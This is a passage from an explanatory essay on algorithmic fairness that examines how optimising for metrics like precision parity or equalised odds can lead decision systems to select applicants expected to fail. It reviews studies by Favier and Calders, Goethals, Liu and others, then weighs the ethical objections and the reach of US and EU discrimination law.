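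A developer might mistake the result for an improvement, because the bank lends to 53 per cent of the lower-base-rate group with the upper cut-off, compared with 41 per cent under the orderly alternative. The strongest applicants in the other group lose out, but neither the precision nor the profit figures would draw attention to them.

Baumann and colleagues also tested real data. They trained a model to predict reoffending from the records of defendants whom the COMPAS risk tool had scored, and treated detention as the selection. They tried three ways of weighing wrongful detention against wrongful release, and none produced an upper cut-off. The result came closest to one when they treated releasing a reoffender as ten times as bad as detaining someone harmless. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule detained everyone with a risk above 15 per cent. Precision parity raised that threshold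 to 27 per cent for white defendants and lowered it to 5 per cent for non-white defendants. Precision was then 49 per cent in both groups, about the same as the base rate among non-white defendants. The researchers remark that if the non-white group had been much smaller, the best rule would have had an upper cut-off and released that group's highest-risk members.

The paper's only worked example of an upper cut-off under precision parity therefore uses an invented population. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann's 2025 dissertation, describes ordinary thresholds as optimal "in most cases", but this summarises the mathematics and is not a count of real systems. The COMPAS result is still a warning of a different kind, because a fairness requirement led to the detention of more people from the group it might have been expected to protect, even though the order of selection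 within each group did not change.

Theorem 3 also doesn't explain the university's plan. The women's base rate there is 30 per cent and the required precision is 60 per cent, so a university that gained from each extra admission at that precision would lower the women's threshold honestly. Software given a different goal would arrive at the plan. Suppose a developer tries to limit disruption by asking for equal precision with as few changed decisions as possible. Lowering the threshold would change 200 decisions, rejecting women who are sure to graduate would change 50, and admitting women who are sure to drop out would change only 33. The software would choose the last option, even though the developer never asked it to select women who would fail.

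### Adding a requirement about the people rejected

Precision parity ignores rejected applicants. The *false omission rate* is the share of rejected people who would have succeeded, and a natural repair is to require that it also be equal across groups. Baumann and colleagues use *sufficiency* to mean that both precision and false omission rates are equal. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, cited these two metrics when journalists accused the tool of racial bias.

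This stronger requirement makes disorder more common. Theorem 4 of the paper shows that the most profitable rule satisfying sufficiency breaks within-group order in every group but one, unless the rules that are best for precision alone also happen to produce equal false omission rates.

The reason is that a group's precision and the number of people selected from it together determine its false omission rate. With *N* people in the group and *n* selected,

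false omission rate = (*N* × base rate − *n* × precision) / (*N* − *n*)

An ordinary threshold at the required precision fixes *n*, and the two groups usually have different false omission rates. To equalise these rates without changing precision, the decision-maker has to select fewer people from one group while keeping the same proportion of successes and failures among those selected. Raising the threshold can't do this because it removes the lowest-scoring people first, which raises precision.

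In the university example, the honest route gives both groups a precision of 60 per cent. Among rejected applicants, 15 per cent of the men and 17.1 per cent of the women would have graduated. The university could equalise these two rates by rejecting 50 of its 1,000 admitted men by lot. About 30 of the 50 would have graduated, so the men's precision would stay at 60 per cent and their false omission rate would rise to 17.1 per cent. But this would not benefit any woman, and a man with excellent prospects could lose his place while one who had barely cleared the threshold kept his.

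With more than two groups, the decision-maker has fewer combinations of precision and false omission rate to choose from, and may have to depart further from the order to reach one. Sometimes no combination is achievable in every group, so no rule can satisfy sufficiency.

### Which metrics always leave an orderly solution

Favier and Calders asked more generally for which fairness metrics the software can always find a best solution that does not cherry-pick. In their version, the software maximises the rule's performance minus the gap between the groups on the chosen metric. Performance can mean profit, accuracy or any other measure that never falls when a rule gets better at recognising both future successes and future failures.

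Their answer uses the ROC curve, which plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. In their example, half the population has a 90 per cent chance of success and half has a 30 per cent chance. If there are 100 people, the strong half contains 45 future successes and 5 future failures, and the weak half contains 15 and 35. The table shows where several selection rules fall on the plot.

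| Whom the rule selects | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| All the strong | 75% | 12.5% |
| All the strong and half the weak | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% |
| Four-fifths of the strong and a fifth of the weak | 65% | 27.5% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% |

The first four rules lie on the ROC curve. The last two lie below it because they turn away strong candidates while selecting weak ones. At a false positive rate of 27.5 per cent, a rule that followed the order could reach a true positive rate of 79 per cent instead of 65. Theorem 6 of Favier and Calders shows more generally that, provided nobody's outcome is certain in advance, a rule respects within-group order if and only if it lies on the ROC curve of each group, apart from exceptions too rare to affect the rates. The rule in the third row respects the order even though it splits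 the weak half, because the people in that half have identical probabilities.

Whether optimisation leads to cherry-picking therefore depends on whether a rule below the curve can always move up to it without widening the gap between the groups. For three common metrics it can:

- Under selection-rate parity, the decision-maker can swap a weak person it has selected for a stronger one it has rejected. Performance improves and the selection rate stays the same.
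- Under true positive rate parity, it can keep the same share of future successes and reject more future failures.
- Under false positive rate parity, it can keep the same share of future failures and select more future successes.

For these three metrics, at least one of the best solutions respects within-group order, whatever the measure of performance (Theorem 8). The underlying condition is that selecting more future successes and rejecting more future failures must never push the metric in the same direction (Theorem 7).

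Precision fails this condition because both improvements raise it. If the women's precision is higher than the men's, replacing a weak female candidate with a stronger one widens the gap. The software may then score better by keeping the weak candidate.

For the other three metrics, the guarantee is only that at least one of the best solutions is orderly. Other equally good solutions may involve cherry-picking, and a program may return one of those or stop before it finds any of the best solutions. The guarantee also assumes that the success probabilities are correct. Even so, a university that breaks within-group order under selection-rate parity can't say that the metric required this.

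Favier and Calders prove a negative result for precision (Theorem 9). It applies to *strict* measures of performance, meaning metrics that rise whenever a rule improves on one side without getting worse on the other. Precision is strict, but the true positive rate isn't, because it doesn't change when a rule rejects one more future failure. They show that if a strict metric takes different values at different points on a population's ROC curve, one can divide that population into two groups and choose a performance measure so that every best solution cherry-picks.

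The proof constructs such a case, in which one group is a small minority whose outcomes are slightly harder to predict. The majority is so large that the best rule for it sets the metric value the minority has to match. The performance measure is then constructed so that, among the ways of matching that value, a point below the minority's ROC curve scores best. Both the groups and the measure are chosen to produce this result. Theorem 9 therefore shows that optimising for precision parity isn't always safe, but it doesn't show that any particular lender or university, with its own applicants and goals, will cherry-pick.

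Favier and Calders expect cherry-picking to happen "sufficiently often", because organisations often have poorer data on marginalised groups and so predict their outcomes less well. They do not claim that every fairness problem leads to it, or that it happens for every way of dividing a population. Poorer predictions for marginalised groups make one part of the proof realistic, but real performance measures may not resemble the one constructed in the proof. Nobody knows how often cherry-picking arises in practice. Favier and Calders explain that finding out would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true success probabilities.

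They also return to the university with some algebra, in their Example 6. Let *k* be the precision for men, which the university will not change, and let *t* be the success rate at which an admission breaks even for the university. If the women's precision must also be *k*, the total value of admitting women is

value = (*k* − *t*) × number of women admitted

When *t* is greater than *k*, each woman admitted is a loss to the university on average. If *k* is two-thirds and *t* is 0.7, admitting 100 women loses it the equivalent of 3.3 graduates. Admitting a few women out of order is then better for the university than lowering the threshold and admitting many, but the optimal solution is to admit none.

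The example shows that optimising for an apparently reasonable goal can produce very bad results, but it has two limits as evidence about cherry-picking. First, the optimal solution respects within-group order, because a university that admits no women hasn't selected any woman ahead of a stronger one. Favier and Calders acknowledge that cherry-picking would be the best choice only under a different performance measure. Second, the example depends on a decision, made before the optimisation begins, to treat men more generously. If the university applied the same break-even point to men, it would admit only those with at least a 70 per cent chance of graduating, and the men's precision would be at least 70 per cent instead of 67.

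### Decisions made by lot

Some well-known methods openly break within-group order because they make part of the decision at random. Equalised odds is the main case, because it requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Suppose the best available threshold for another group gives a true positive rate of 65 per cent and a false positive rate of 27.5 per cent. No threshold in the population of strong and weak candidates produces both rates, but selecting four-fifths of the strong candidates and a fifth of the weak ones does. If the decision-maker has no other information about the candidates, it has to draw lots, and some people with a 90 per cent chance of success will lose out to people with a 30 per cent chance.

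When the decision-maker has a score for each person, Hardt and colleagues limit the lottery to people whose scores fall between two thresholds. When it has only a model's yes-or-no predictions, their procedure calculates what share of the yeses and what share of the noes to reverse in each group, then picks those people at random. This version is cruder, because someone who barely received a yes is as likely to lose it as someone who was almost certain to succeed. If the decision-maker needs to equalise only true positive rates, one fixed threshold per group is enough, without a lottery.

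Hardt and colleagues designed these randomised procedures to reduce discrimination, and they published both that aim and how the procedures work. Yet in a list of decisions, the effect can look like deliberate error.

The method of Pleiss and colleagues, which replaces some scores with the group average to equalise one kind of error while keeping scores calibrated, is a lottery on the scores themselves. The share of the better-predicted group whose scores it replaces is

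α = (cost in the worse-predicted group − cost in the better-predicted group) / (cost if everyone in the better-predicted group got the average − its present cost)

This α is unrelated to the earlier profit figure. If the three costs were 0.30, 0.24 and 0.40, the method would replace the scores of 37.5 per cent of the better-predicted group with the group's average. Suppose that average is 40 per cent and a lender approves everyone above 45 per cent. The lender would reject an applicant with a score of 90 per cent if the method replaced it, but would approve an applicant who kept her score of 50 per cent.

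The size of the lottery depends on how unequal the errors are initially. In a test on heart disease data from 906 adults, Pleiss and colleagues compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups already had similar weighted error rates, so the method had little to change. On census data, it equalised the rate at which the model underestimated the incomes of men and women, but widened the gap in overestimates. The researchers prove more generally that if base rates differ, calibrated scores can't equalise two differently weighted error rates across groups unless they predict perfectly.

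The researchers raise two objections to their own method. Only the unfairness of choosing people at random may be avoidable, because another algorithm might spread the burden more evenly within the group.

Altered scores also make the results harder to check. The lender in the example approves everyone whose final score is above 45 and nobody below it, so its decisions follow the order of those scores exactly. Favier and Calders warn that the same could happen with any scores that software has optimised for fairness. A developer who sets a careful threshold for each group could still be cherry-picking, because the scores may already place weaker candidates above stronger ones.

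### What bias-mitigation software does to rankings

Developers can download ready-made tools for reducing the gap between groups. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how far seven such methods reorder people within each group. They used five standard datasets, ranging from 649 to 60,420 people, which cover income in the United States, reoffending in Broward County, occupations in the Netherlands, American law students' bar exam results and Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary neural network, applied each method with its default settings, and compared the ranking before and after.

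They used *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of people whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed. A value of 1 means the ranking is unchanged, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the ranking is completely reversed. At 0.8, one pair in ten is in reversed order.

Four of the methods produce new scores. *Learning fair representations* recodes the data to hide group membership. The *disparate impact remover* adjusts the data to weaken its connection with group membership. *Adversarial debiasing* trains the model against a second model that predicts each person's group. The *meta fair classifier* builds a chosen fairness metric into the training. The table gives tau for the protected group first and the other group second.

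| Dataset and protected group | Fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income, women | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Dutch occupations, women | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
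| Bar exam, non-white students | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.91 | −0.87 / −0.74 |
| Mathematics grades, boys | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.79 |

All four methods changed the order of people within groups on every dataset. The disparate impact remover is meant to preserve that order when it adjusts the data, but the final model still reversed about 14 per cent of pairs of women on the income data.

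Learning fair representations had the most extreme effects. On the income data it gave a favourable prediction to 0.5 per cent of people, although 24 per cent had high incomes. On the Dutch data it gave everybody a favourable prediction. It achieved selection-rate parity, with almost no gap in selection rates in the first case and none in the second. Within each group, however, it ranked people about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Running a published method on its default settings had produced the careless version of the practice, though tuning, which the researchers did not do, might have given a better result.

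The meta fair classifier's result on the bar exam data needs more caution, because it looks more like the product of a program that had swapped the meanings of pass and fail than an effect of pursuing fairness. The AUC for non-white students was 0.146, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.854, slightly better than the original model's 0.848. Goethals and colleagues take this near-total reversal as a sign of how random the effects can be.

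A lower tau also doesn't prove that a method has cherry-picked. Cherry-picking is defined by people's true success probabilities, whereas tau compares two models' estimates, and the second model's may be better. On the income data, adversarial debiasing reversed the order of 11 per cent of pairs of women, yet its AUC for women rose from 0.811 to 0.834. Training the same ordinary network twice would probably also reorder some pairs, and the researchers give no baseline for this. The clearest evidence of harm is a changed order together with worse predictions, as when the "learning fair representations" method cut the AUC for African American defendants from 0.814 to 0.588.

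The other three methods change only the decisions and not the scores, so their tau is necessarily 1. Two of them, *threshold optimisation* and *reject option classification*, shift the cut-off in each group, which preserves the order. The third, the *equalised odds* procedure, reverses predictions at random. Goethals and colleagues point out that this reorders people in practice, because someone with a low score can gain a favourable decision while someone in the same group with a high score loses one. A check of the scores alone would miss this reordering.

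Goethals and colleagues accept that reordering people can make sense if the original data were biased against some members of a group more than others. But they object that these methods reorder people without claiming to correct any such bias, and that the usual comparisons of accuracy and fairness don't show the reordering.

Software can also choose people within a group by something other than their prospects, as a more recent study by McConvey and colleagues shows. One of the methods they tested on Ontario student records estimates how much each student's prediction would change if the student belonged to a different demographic group. Within the group it treats as disadvantaged, it then corrects the predictions of the students with the largest estimated changes. The method does nothing to preserve those students' ranking by how likely they are to struggle. The researchers' version also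 treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one without checking the actual disparities. When they applied it to residency status, the favourable corrections went to students in the group that was already better off.

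## Who is wronged: the ethical case and the replies

Four parties might complain about the university's plan: the women it admits because it expects them to drop out, the stronger women it rejects, women as a group, and the regulator and public who rely on its figures. The university has an answer to each, but some answers are better than others.

### The people selected to fail

Some applicants don't benefit from being selected. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, contrast a job interview, which they assume is good for any qualified applicant, with a loan, which helps a borrower who repays and harms one who defaults. A university place is like the loan if dropping out leaves a student with debts and a record of failure, but more like the interview if the course is free and nobody holds an unfinished degree against her.

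Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this kind of harm for credit. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If her probability of repaying is *p*, then

expected change in score = 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. They applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the default rates at each score for Black and white borrowers. They then compared a bank that maximises profit with banks that must also meet selection-rate parity or true positive rate parity.

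The results depended on how much the bank lost from defaults. When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank broke even on borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and requiring equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score. Black applicants had lower scores on average and made up only 18 per cent of the simulated population, so it was cheaper for the bank to equalise the rates by lending to many more of them than by turning away white customers. When a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that requiring equal rates did not lower the Black group's average. Neither profit maximisation nor true positive rate parity lowered it in either case. The model assumes how many points borrowers' scores gain or lose after a loan, and it covers only one round of lending.

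The bank in this model lends in order of score, but harms the group by lending too far down the ranking. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any given number of loans, lending in this order gives the group its best average outcome, so choosing weaker borrowers instead can only make that outcome worse.

But the honest and washed routes to equal precision involve different numbers of people. Suppose the women in the university example were borrowers with the same gains and losses. On the honest route, the bank lends to 200 more women, half of whom repay, and their scores fall by 7,500 points in total. On the washed route, it lends to 33 women, all of whom default, and their scores fall by 4,950. By this measure the washed route does less damage, so the objection to it can't be that it harms the group more overall. But each woman it lends to has no chance of coming out ahead, compared with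 an even chance on the honest route.

The size of the harm also depends on what would have happened to her if she had been rejected. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to cases where rejection lowers a person's score too. The table shows the average effect, in points, of selecting a woman instead of rejecting her, under several such assumptions. It covers a woman with an even chance of success and one who is certain to fail.

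| Success | Failure | Rejection | Even chance | Certain to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +75 | −150 | 0 | −37.5 | −150 |
| +150 | −150 | 0 | 0 | −150 |
| +75 | −150 | −50 | +12.5 | −100 |
| +75 | 0 | −50 | +87.5 | +50 |

The first row uses the figures from Liu and colleagues. The last row resembles a medical example in which an untreated disease gets worse but a failed treatment does no harm, so even a patient who is certain not to respond loses nothing by being treated. In the other three rows, the woman who is certain to fail is clearly worse off for being selected, while the woman with an even chance may gain or lose.

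The university's defence is that it gave these women an opportunity they would otherwise not have had. This defence is good for the honest route, weaker if the university admits women by lottery from the bottom 700, where about one in six would graduate, and weakest for the women it picks because they are almost sure to drop out.

The university could add that predictions are often wrong. A woman with poor prospects on paper may know things about herself that are not in her file, and Liu and colleagues find that parity requirements are less likely to harm a group whose prospects the bank underestimates. But the university can't consistently justify admitting the women by their chance of success, because its plan satisfies the law only if they fail. Every graduate among the 33 would push the women's success rate back up.

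It also matters whether the people selected were told that they were expected to fail. Weerts and colleagues describe *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities are fair only if they result from free, informed choice and not from luck. A woman who knew the prediction and what she stood to lose, and enrolled anyway, would have much less to complain about. An applicant who hears nothing will probably take the offer as a sign that the university expects her to cope, and she might decline if it told her that it doesn't.

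The defence that selected people gain an opportunity does not apply to a court that equalises false positive rates by detaining more harmless people, because detention harms them.

### The stronger applicants in the same group

The washed route leaves out the 200 women ranked 101 to 300, half of whom would have graduated. The university can reply that it has taken nothing from them, since it was already going to reject them and would still have done so if it had closed the gap by raising the admission standard for men. This is a fair answer to the claim that these women had a right to a place. But the university created 33 extra places for women and gave them all to weaker applicants. At least 33 of the stronger women lost out to applicants the university preferred because they were likely to fail.

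*Formal equality of opportunity* explains what is wrong with this better than the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. The similar-treatment principle doesn't quite fit because a woman with an even chance of graduating and a woman with almost none are not similar, and it doesn't settle which of two dissimilar people should come first. Weerts and colleagues describe formal equality of opportunity as the idea that positions should be open to everyone and that selectors should judge applicants only on relevant attributes. The university does look at a relevant attribute, the chance of graduating, but it counts a low chance in an applicant's favour.

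Fleisher argues that similar treatment can't define fairness. A decision-maker can treat similar people alike and still treat them unfairly. For example, a university that rejected every woman would treat all women alike. The principle also depends on earlier moral judgements about which similarities matter, and those judgements may reflect the biases of the people who make them. Sometimes several values matter and there is no common scale for combining them.

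These criticisms give the university another possible reply. If an applicant's chance of graduating is not the only thing that matters, a selector may have good reason to depart from a ranking based on it. The university might favour an applicant who needs the place more, or one whose record understates her ability because of bias within the group. But to make this reply, the university has to say what the 33 women have in their favour, and its only reason for choosing them is that they will drop out. Even a lottery, which is open to the objection that it decides people's futures by chance, gives no advantage to applicants who are likely to fail.

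### The group's reputation

Favier and Calders worry that cherry-picking reinforces stereotypes. In their example, a company uses a hiring model designed to avoid age discrimination, and the model selects the worse of two young candidates. A colleague who already believes young people are lazy sees the new employee underperform and feels vindicated.

How well this objection applies to the university depends on the metric. With precision parity, 60 per cent of the admitted women graduate, the same as the men, so an observer who compares the two rates learns nothing bad about women. The honest route also produces 60 per cent, and either way women lose the evidence that those admitted had been doing better than men. The damage is far more visible when the university washes false positive rates or selection rates, because the women's graduation rate then falls to 26 or 16 per cent.

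Even with precision parity, people may draw conclusions from the extra admissions themselves. Half of the women added on the honest route graduate, but none of the 33 on the washed route do. An opponent of the law could point to those 33 as proof that it forces universities to take women who can't cope. Later applicants would also have only 80 women graduates to look up to, instead of 180.

The university might reply that prejudiced observers are responsible for their own bad reasoning. That reply would be more persuasive if the university had told observers how it chose the women. A colleague who knew that it had selected women it expected to fail would have no reason to generalise from their failure. Favier and Calders describe stereotyping as a plausible risk but don't measure it, so it is the least certain of the harms.

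A record of failure can also affect later decisions without anyone being prejudiced. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and nothing ever raises it. As the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, the group's average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's decisions became more accurate in the next round. Earlier, the lender had wrongly rejected some people who would have repaid. Once borrowers had defaulted and their scores had dropped, rejecting them was more often correct. A lender could therefore damage a group's prospects and then report better accuracy, although the improvement disappeared when the researchers counted only the lender's profits and losses on the loans it made.

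Accepting more people doesn't have to work out this way. In another simulation, where repayment raised scores by 75 points, the lender did better in the next round by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, because borrowers who repaid came back as safer customers. That gain depends on some of them repaying, and none will if the lender picks people who are certain to default.

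### Deception when nobody is worse off

Suppose the women who drop out lose nothing, because the course is free and they enjoy their few weeks there. Suppose also that the stronger women all find places elsewhere and that nobody thinks less of women as a result. The university would still be misleading the regulator, which asks for equal success rates because it wants to know whether the university holds women to a higher standard. The university does, and has arranged its admissions to hide it.

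It can reply that the figure is true and that it gave the regulator exactly what the law required. But someone can mislead with a true statement if they know the listener will infer something false from it. A landlord who shows a flat on the one day the neighbours are away misleads the tenant about the noise without lying. The reply would be stronger if the purpose of the law were equal success rates for their own sake, but it is hard to see why it would be. A high success rate among admitted women does not itself benefit women, and lowering it helps them only if it falls because more of them get a fair chance.

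The deception also affects people outside the university. An honest competitor that lowered its threshold would take on 200 more students, with the work they involve, and would report the same 60 per cent. Applicants choosing between the two could not tell them apart.

Disclosure would remove this objection but not the others. If the university published its selection rule next to its success rates, nobody would be misled, but it would still be admitting women it expected to fail. When software cherry-picks without its developer's knowledge, the people it selects and rejects are in the same position as if the developer had intended it.

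Weerts and colleagues argue more generally that choosing a method for meeting a fairness metric is a moral decision, although organisations often treat it as a technical one and leave it to engineers. They want developers to be open about the moral reasoning behind such choices, but the university would find its reasoning hard to publish.

### Whether equal error rates measure fairness at all

The objections so far assume that the university has faked a kind of fairness worth having. Some writers doubt this, at least for metrics based on error rates. If they are right, whoever chose the metric is partly to blame.

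Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. The metric became prominent when the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk tool. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Long replies that one should expect such a gap when equally reliable scores and a single cut-off are applied to groups with different base rates. In the county ProPublica studied, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested.

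He makes the point with a less charged example, in which a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
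| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2 who deserved an A and got a B might complain that his section made him four times as likely to be marked down. Long thinks the student can complain about the error, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section, because a B is equally reliable in both sections.

In the same example, the teacher could fake the metric by giving Bs to six more A papers in Section 1, which would make both rates 40 per cent. Six more students would then have the wrong grade, and nobody in Section 2 would be better off.

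Long thinks fairness depends instead on whether the decision-maker sets the right threshold. A threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. In a simple version that weighs up expected benefits and harms, the decision-maker should select anyone whose probability is above

threshold = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

where each symbol stands for the value of that outcome, not for a number of people. If wrongly admitting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, and both correct decisions are equally good, the threshold is 50 per cent. Groups may need different thresholds if mistakes cost one group more than another. Long suggests, for example, that detention before trial may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities. But different base rates are not a reason to use different thresholds.

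This view doesn't excuse the university. No threshold would lead it to admit a woman with almost no chance of graduating and reject one with an even chance, as long as the stakes are the same for both and it is better to admit future graduates and reject future dropouts. Someone who thinks parity is worthless can still object to the plan because it deliberately gets individual decisions wrong.

The philosopher Brian Hedden also rejects parity of error rates as a measure of fairness in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues support a similar conclusion with medical data in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American patients and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. Screening everyone above that level missed 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes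 but less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with it. Screening white patients above 0.9 per cent risk and Asian patients above 2.5 per cent would give both groups a miss rate of 0.7 per cent. But some white patients would then have tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits to them, and some Asian patients would go without tests that would have helped them, even though doctors would still screen the highest-risk patients first within each group.

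Long's argument concerns error rates, while the law in the university story requires equal precision. Precision is closer to what he thinks matters, because it measures how often a positive decision is right. But like error rates, it can differ between groups held to the same threshold, so a regulator who demands equal precision may be asking a fair university to change its decisions. The university would then have reason to argue with the regulator or try to change the law, but not to admit women who will fail.

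### Whether it matters how the figures became equal

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that equal rates can still be useful evidence where there is no reason to expect a task to be harder for one group than another. For example, speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black people. This gap points to a real fault, which developers could fix by collecting more recordings of Black speakers. Garbling the transcripts of white speakers could also equalize the error rates, but the product would still be just as bad for Black speakers.

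Some people also value an equal distribution for its own sake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how a city with equal numbers of Black and white residents should divide free rides to court. Black residents lived further away, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan produced 730 extra court appearances and gave Black residents about 30 per cent of the rides. An equal split produced 710 extra appearances. Only 19 per cent of respondents chose the most efficient plan, and the equal split was the most popular. The survey suggests that many people would give up some efficiency for equality, though it is small and doesn't settle what the city ought to do.

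They probably wouldn't accept equality by any means. The city could also reach an equal split by giving rides to Black residents who live next to the courthouse and would have turned up anyway. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between treating a fairness constraint as an end in itself and as a means to better outcomes. Someone who takes the first view and cares about nothing else has to count those rides as a success. Anyone who finds that absurd must think the rides should do some good, or that the city should choose the recipients for a decent reason.

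Weerts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what would justify a metric. They argue that equal selection rates can be the right aim when two groups have the same innate potential, unjust circumstances have held one of them back, and selection benefits everyone who receives it. The last condition is not met when a decision-maker selects people expecting them to fail, unless failure does them no harm. Equal selection rates can also be the right aim when two groups are equally qualified but biased measurements make one look weaker.

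But a good reason for wanting a metric to be equal doesn't justify every way of making it so. Weerts and colleagues compare two cases of biased measurement:

- Managers have marked down everyone in one group by roughly the same amount. An employer who lowers that group's threshold to match corrects the error, and the people who gain are those whom the managers underrated.
- A disease is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in one, whose members often have no symptoms. Requiring doctors to treat equal shares makes them treat more people in that group without knowing which of them are ill. The treatment has severe side effects, so some healthy people suffer for the sake of the figure.

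Both end with equal selection rates, but only the employer has removed the unfairness that made equality worth pursuing. The metric stands in for a fair distribution of benefits and harms, and it has moral value only when the method used to equalise it produces that distribution. Weerts and colleagues connect this to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable because they so greatly simplify what people mean by fairness.

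Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), object to reaching parity by levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised the same problem for egalitarianism in general, which is that if equality is all that matters, making the better-off worse off is in one way good even when it helps nobody.

Weerts and colleagues add that levelling down isn't always pointless. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, rejecting a man frees a slot for a woman, but misdiagnosing a patient frees nothing for anyone else. If the university turned away 400 men, it could offer their places to women, but it wants fewer students, so it would leave the places empty.

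The washed route is an odd case of levelling down. It lowers the women's success rate, which was higher than the men's because the university was too strict with women, not because women were better off. No man loses anything, and more women are admitted. The people with reason to complain are particular women within the group the law was meant to protect, so looking for a group that has lost out would miss the problem.

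Mittelstadt and his co-authors would rather set minimum standards for every group than require equal rates. The university would find such standards much harder to evade. If it had to admit at least 60 per cent of the women who would graduate, it would need to admit 100 more of them, and admitting women who would drop out would not help.

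## How discrimination law treats it

No general rule of discrimination law in the United States or the European Union requires equal success rates among the people selected, unlike the law in the university story. Courts ask whether a decision-maker treated someone worse because of her sex or race, and whether a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Showing that success rates are equal doesn't settle either question. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the specific practice of selecting people expected to fail in order to equalise a metric, so lawyers have to reason from similar cases.

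### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, even without hostility. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others and lacks an adequate justification, even if the disadvantage is unintended.

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had confined its Black employees to the labor department. It then required anyone who wanted to transfer out to have a high school diploma or pass two aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black than white employees, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the jobs. Courts later recognized similar claims in housing and credit, and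 in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination.

A disparate-impact case about a job has three steps. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a significantly worse effect on her group. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less harm to her group.

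EU law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation, so the comparison can be with a hypothetical person. *Indirect discrimination* arises when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none.

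### Who could sue the university

An American student would usually need to prove disparate treatment. Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money, but it doesn't cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact regulations of Title VI, the parallel law on race, and lower courts have generally read Title IX the same way. Public universities must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

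Four sets of people might have a claim.

| Who | Complaint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Women rejected under a stricter cut-off | Men with the same prospects got in | Proving that the cut-offs differed |
| Stronger women passed over for the 33 | The university preferred weaker women | The person who got the place was also a woman |
| The 33 women admitted to drop out | The university used them to fix a figure | On paper, they received a benefit |
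| Rejected men with better prospects than the 33 | Weaker women got in because of their sex | Showing that they were next in line |

The women rejected under a stricter cut-off than the men's have the simplest case. To prove it, they need either the two cut-offs or records of admitted men whose predicted success was lower than theirs. Equal graduation rates are not a defence, because choosing other women later doesn't change how the university treated the women it rejected.

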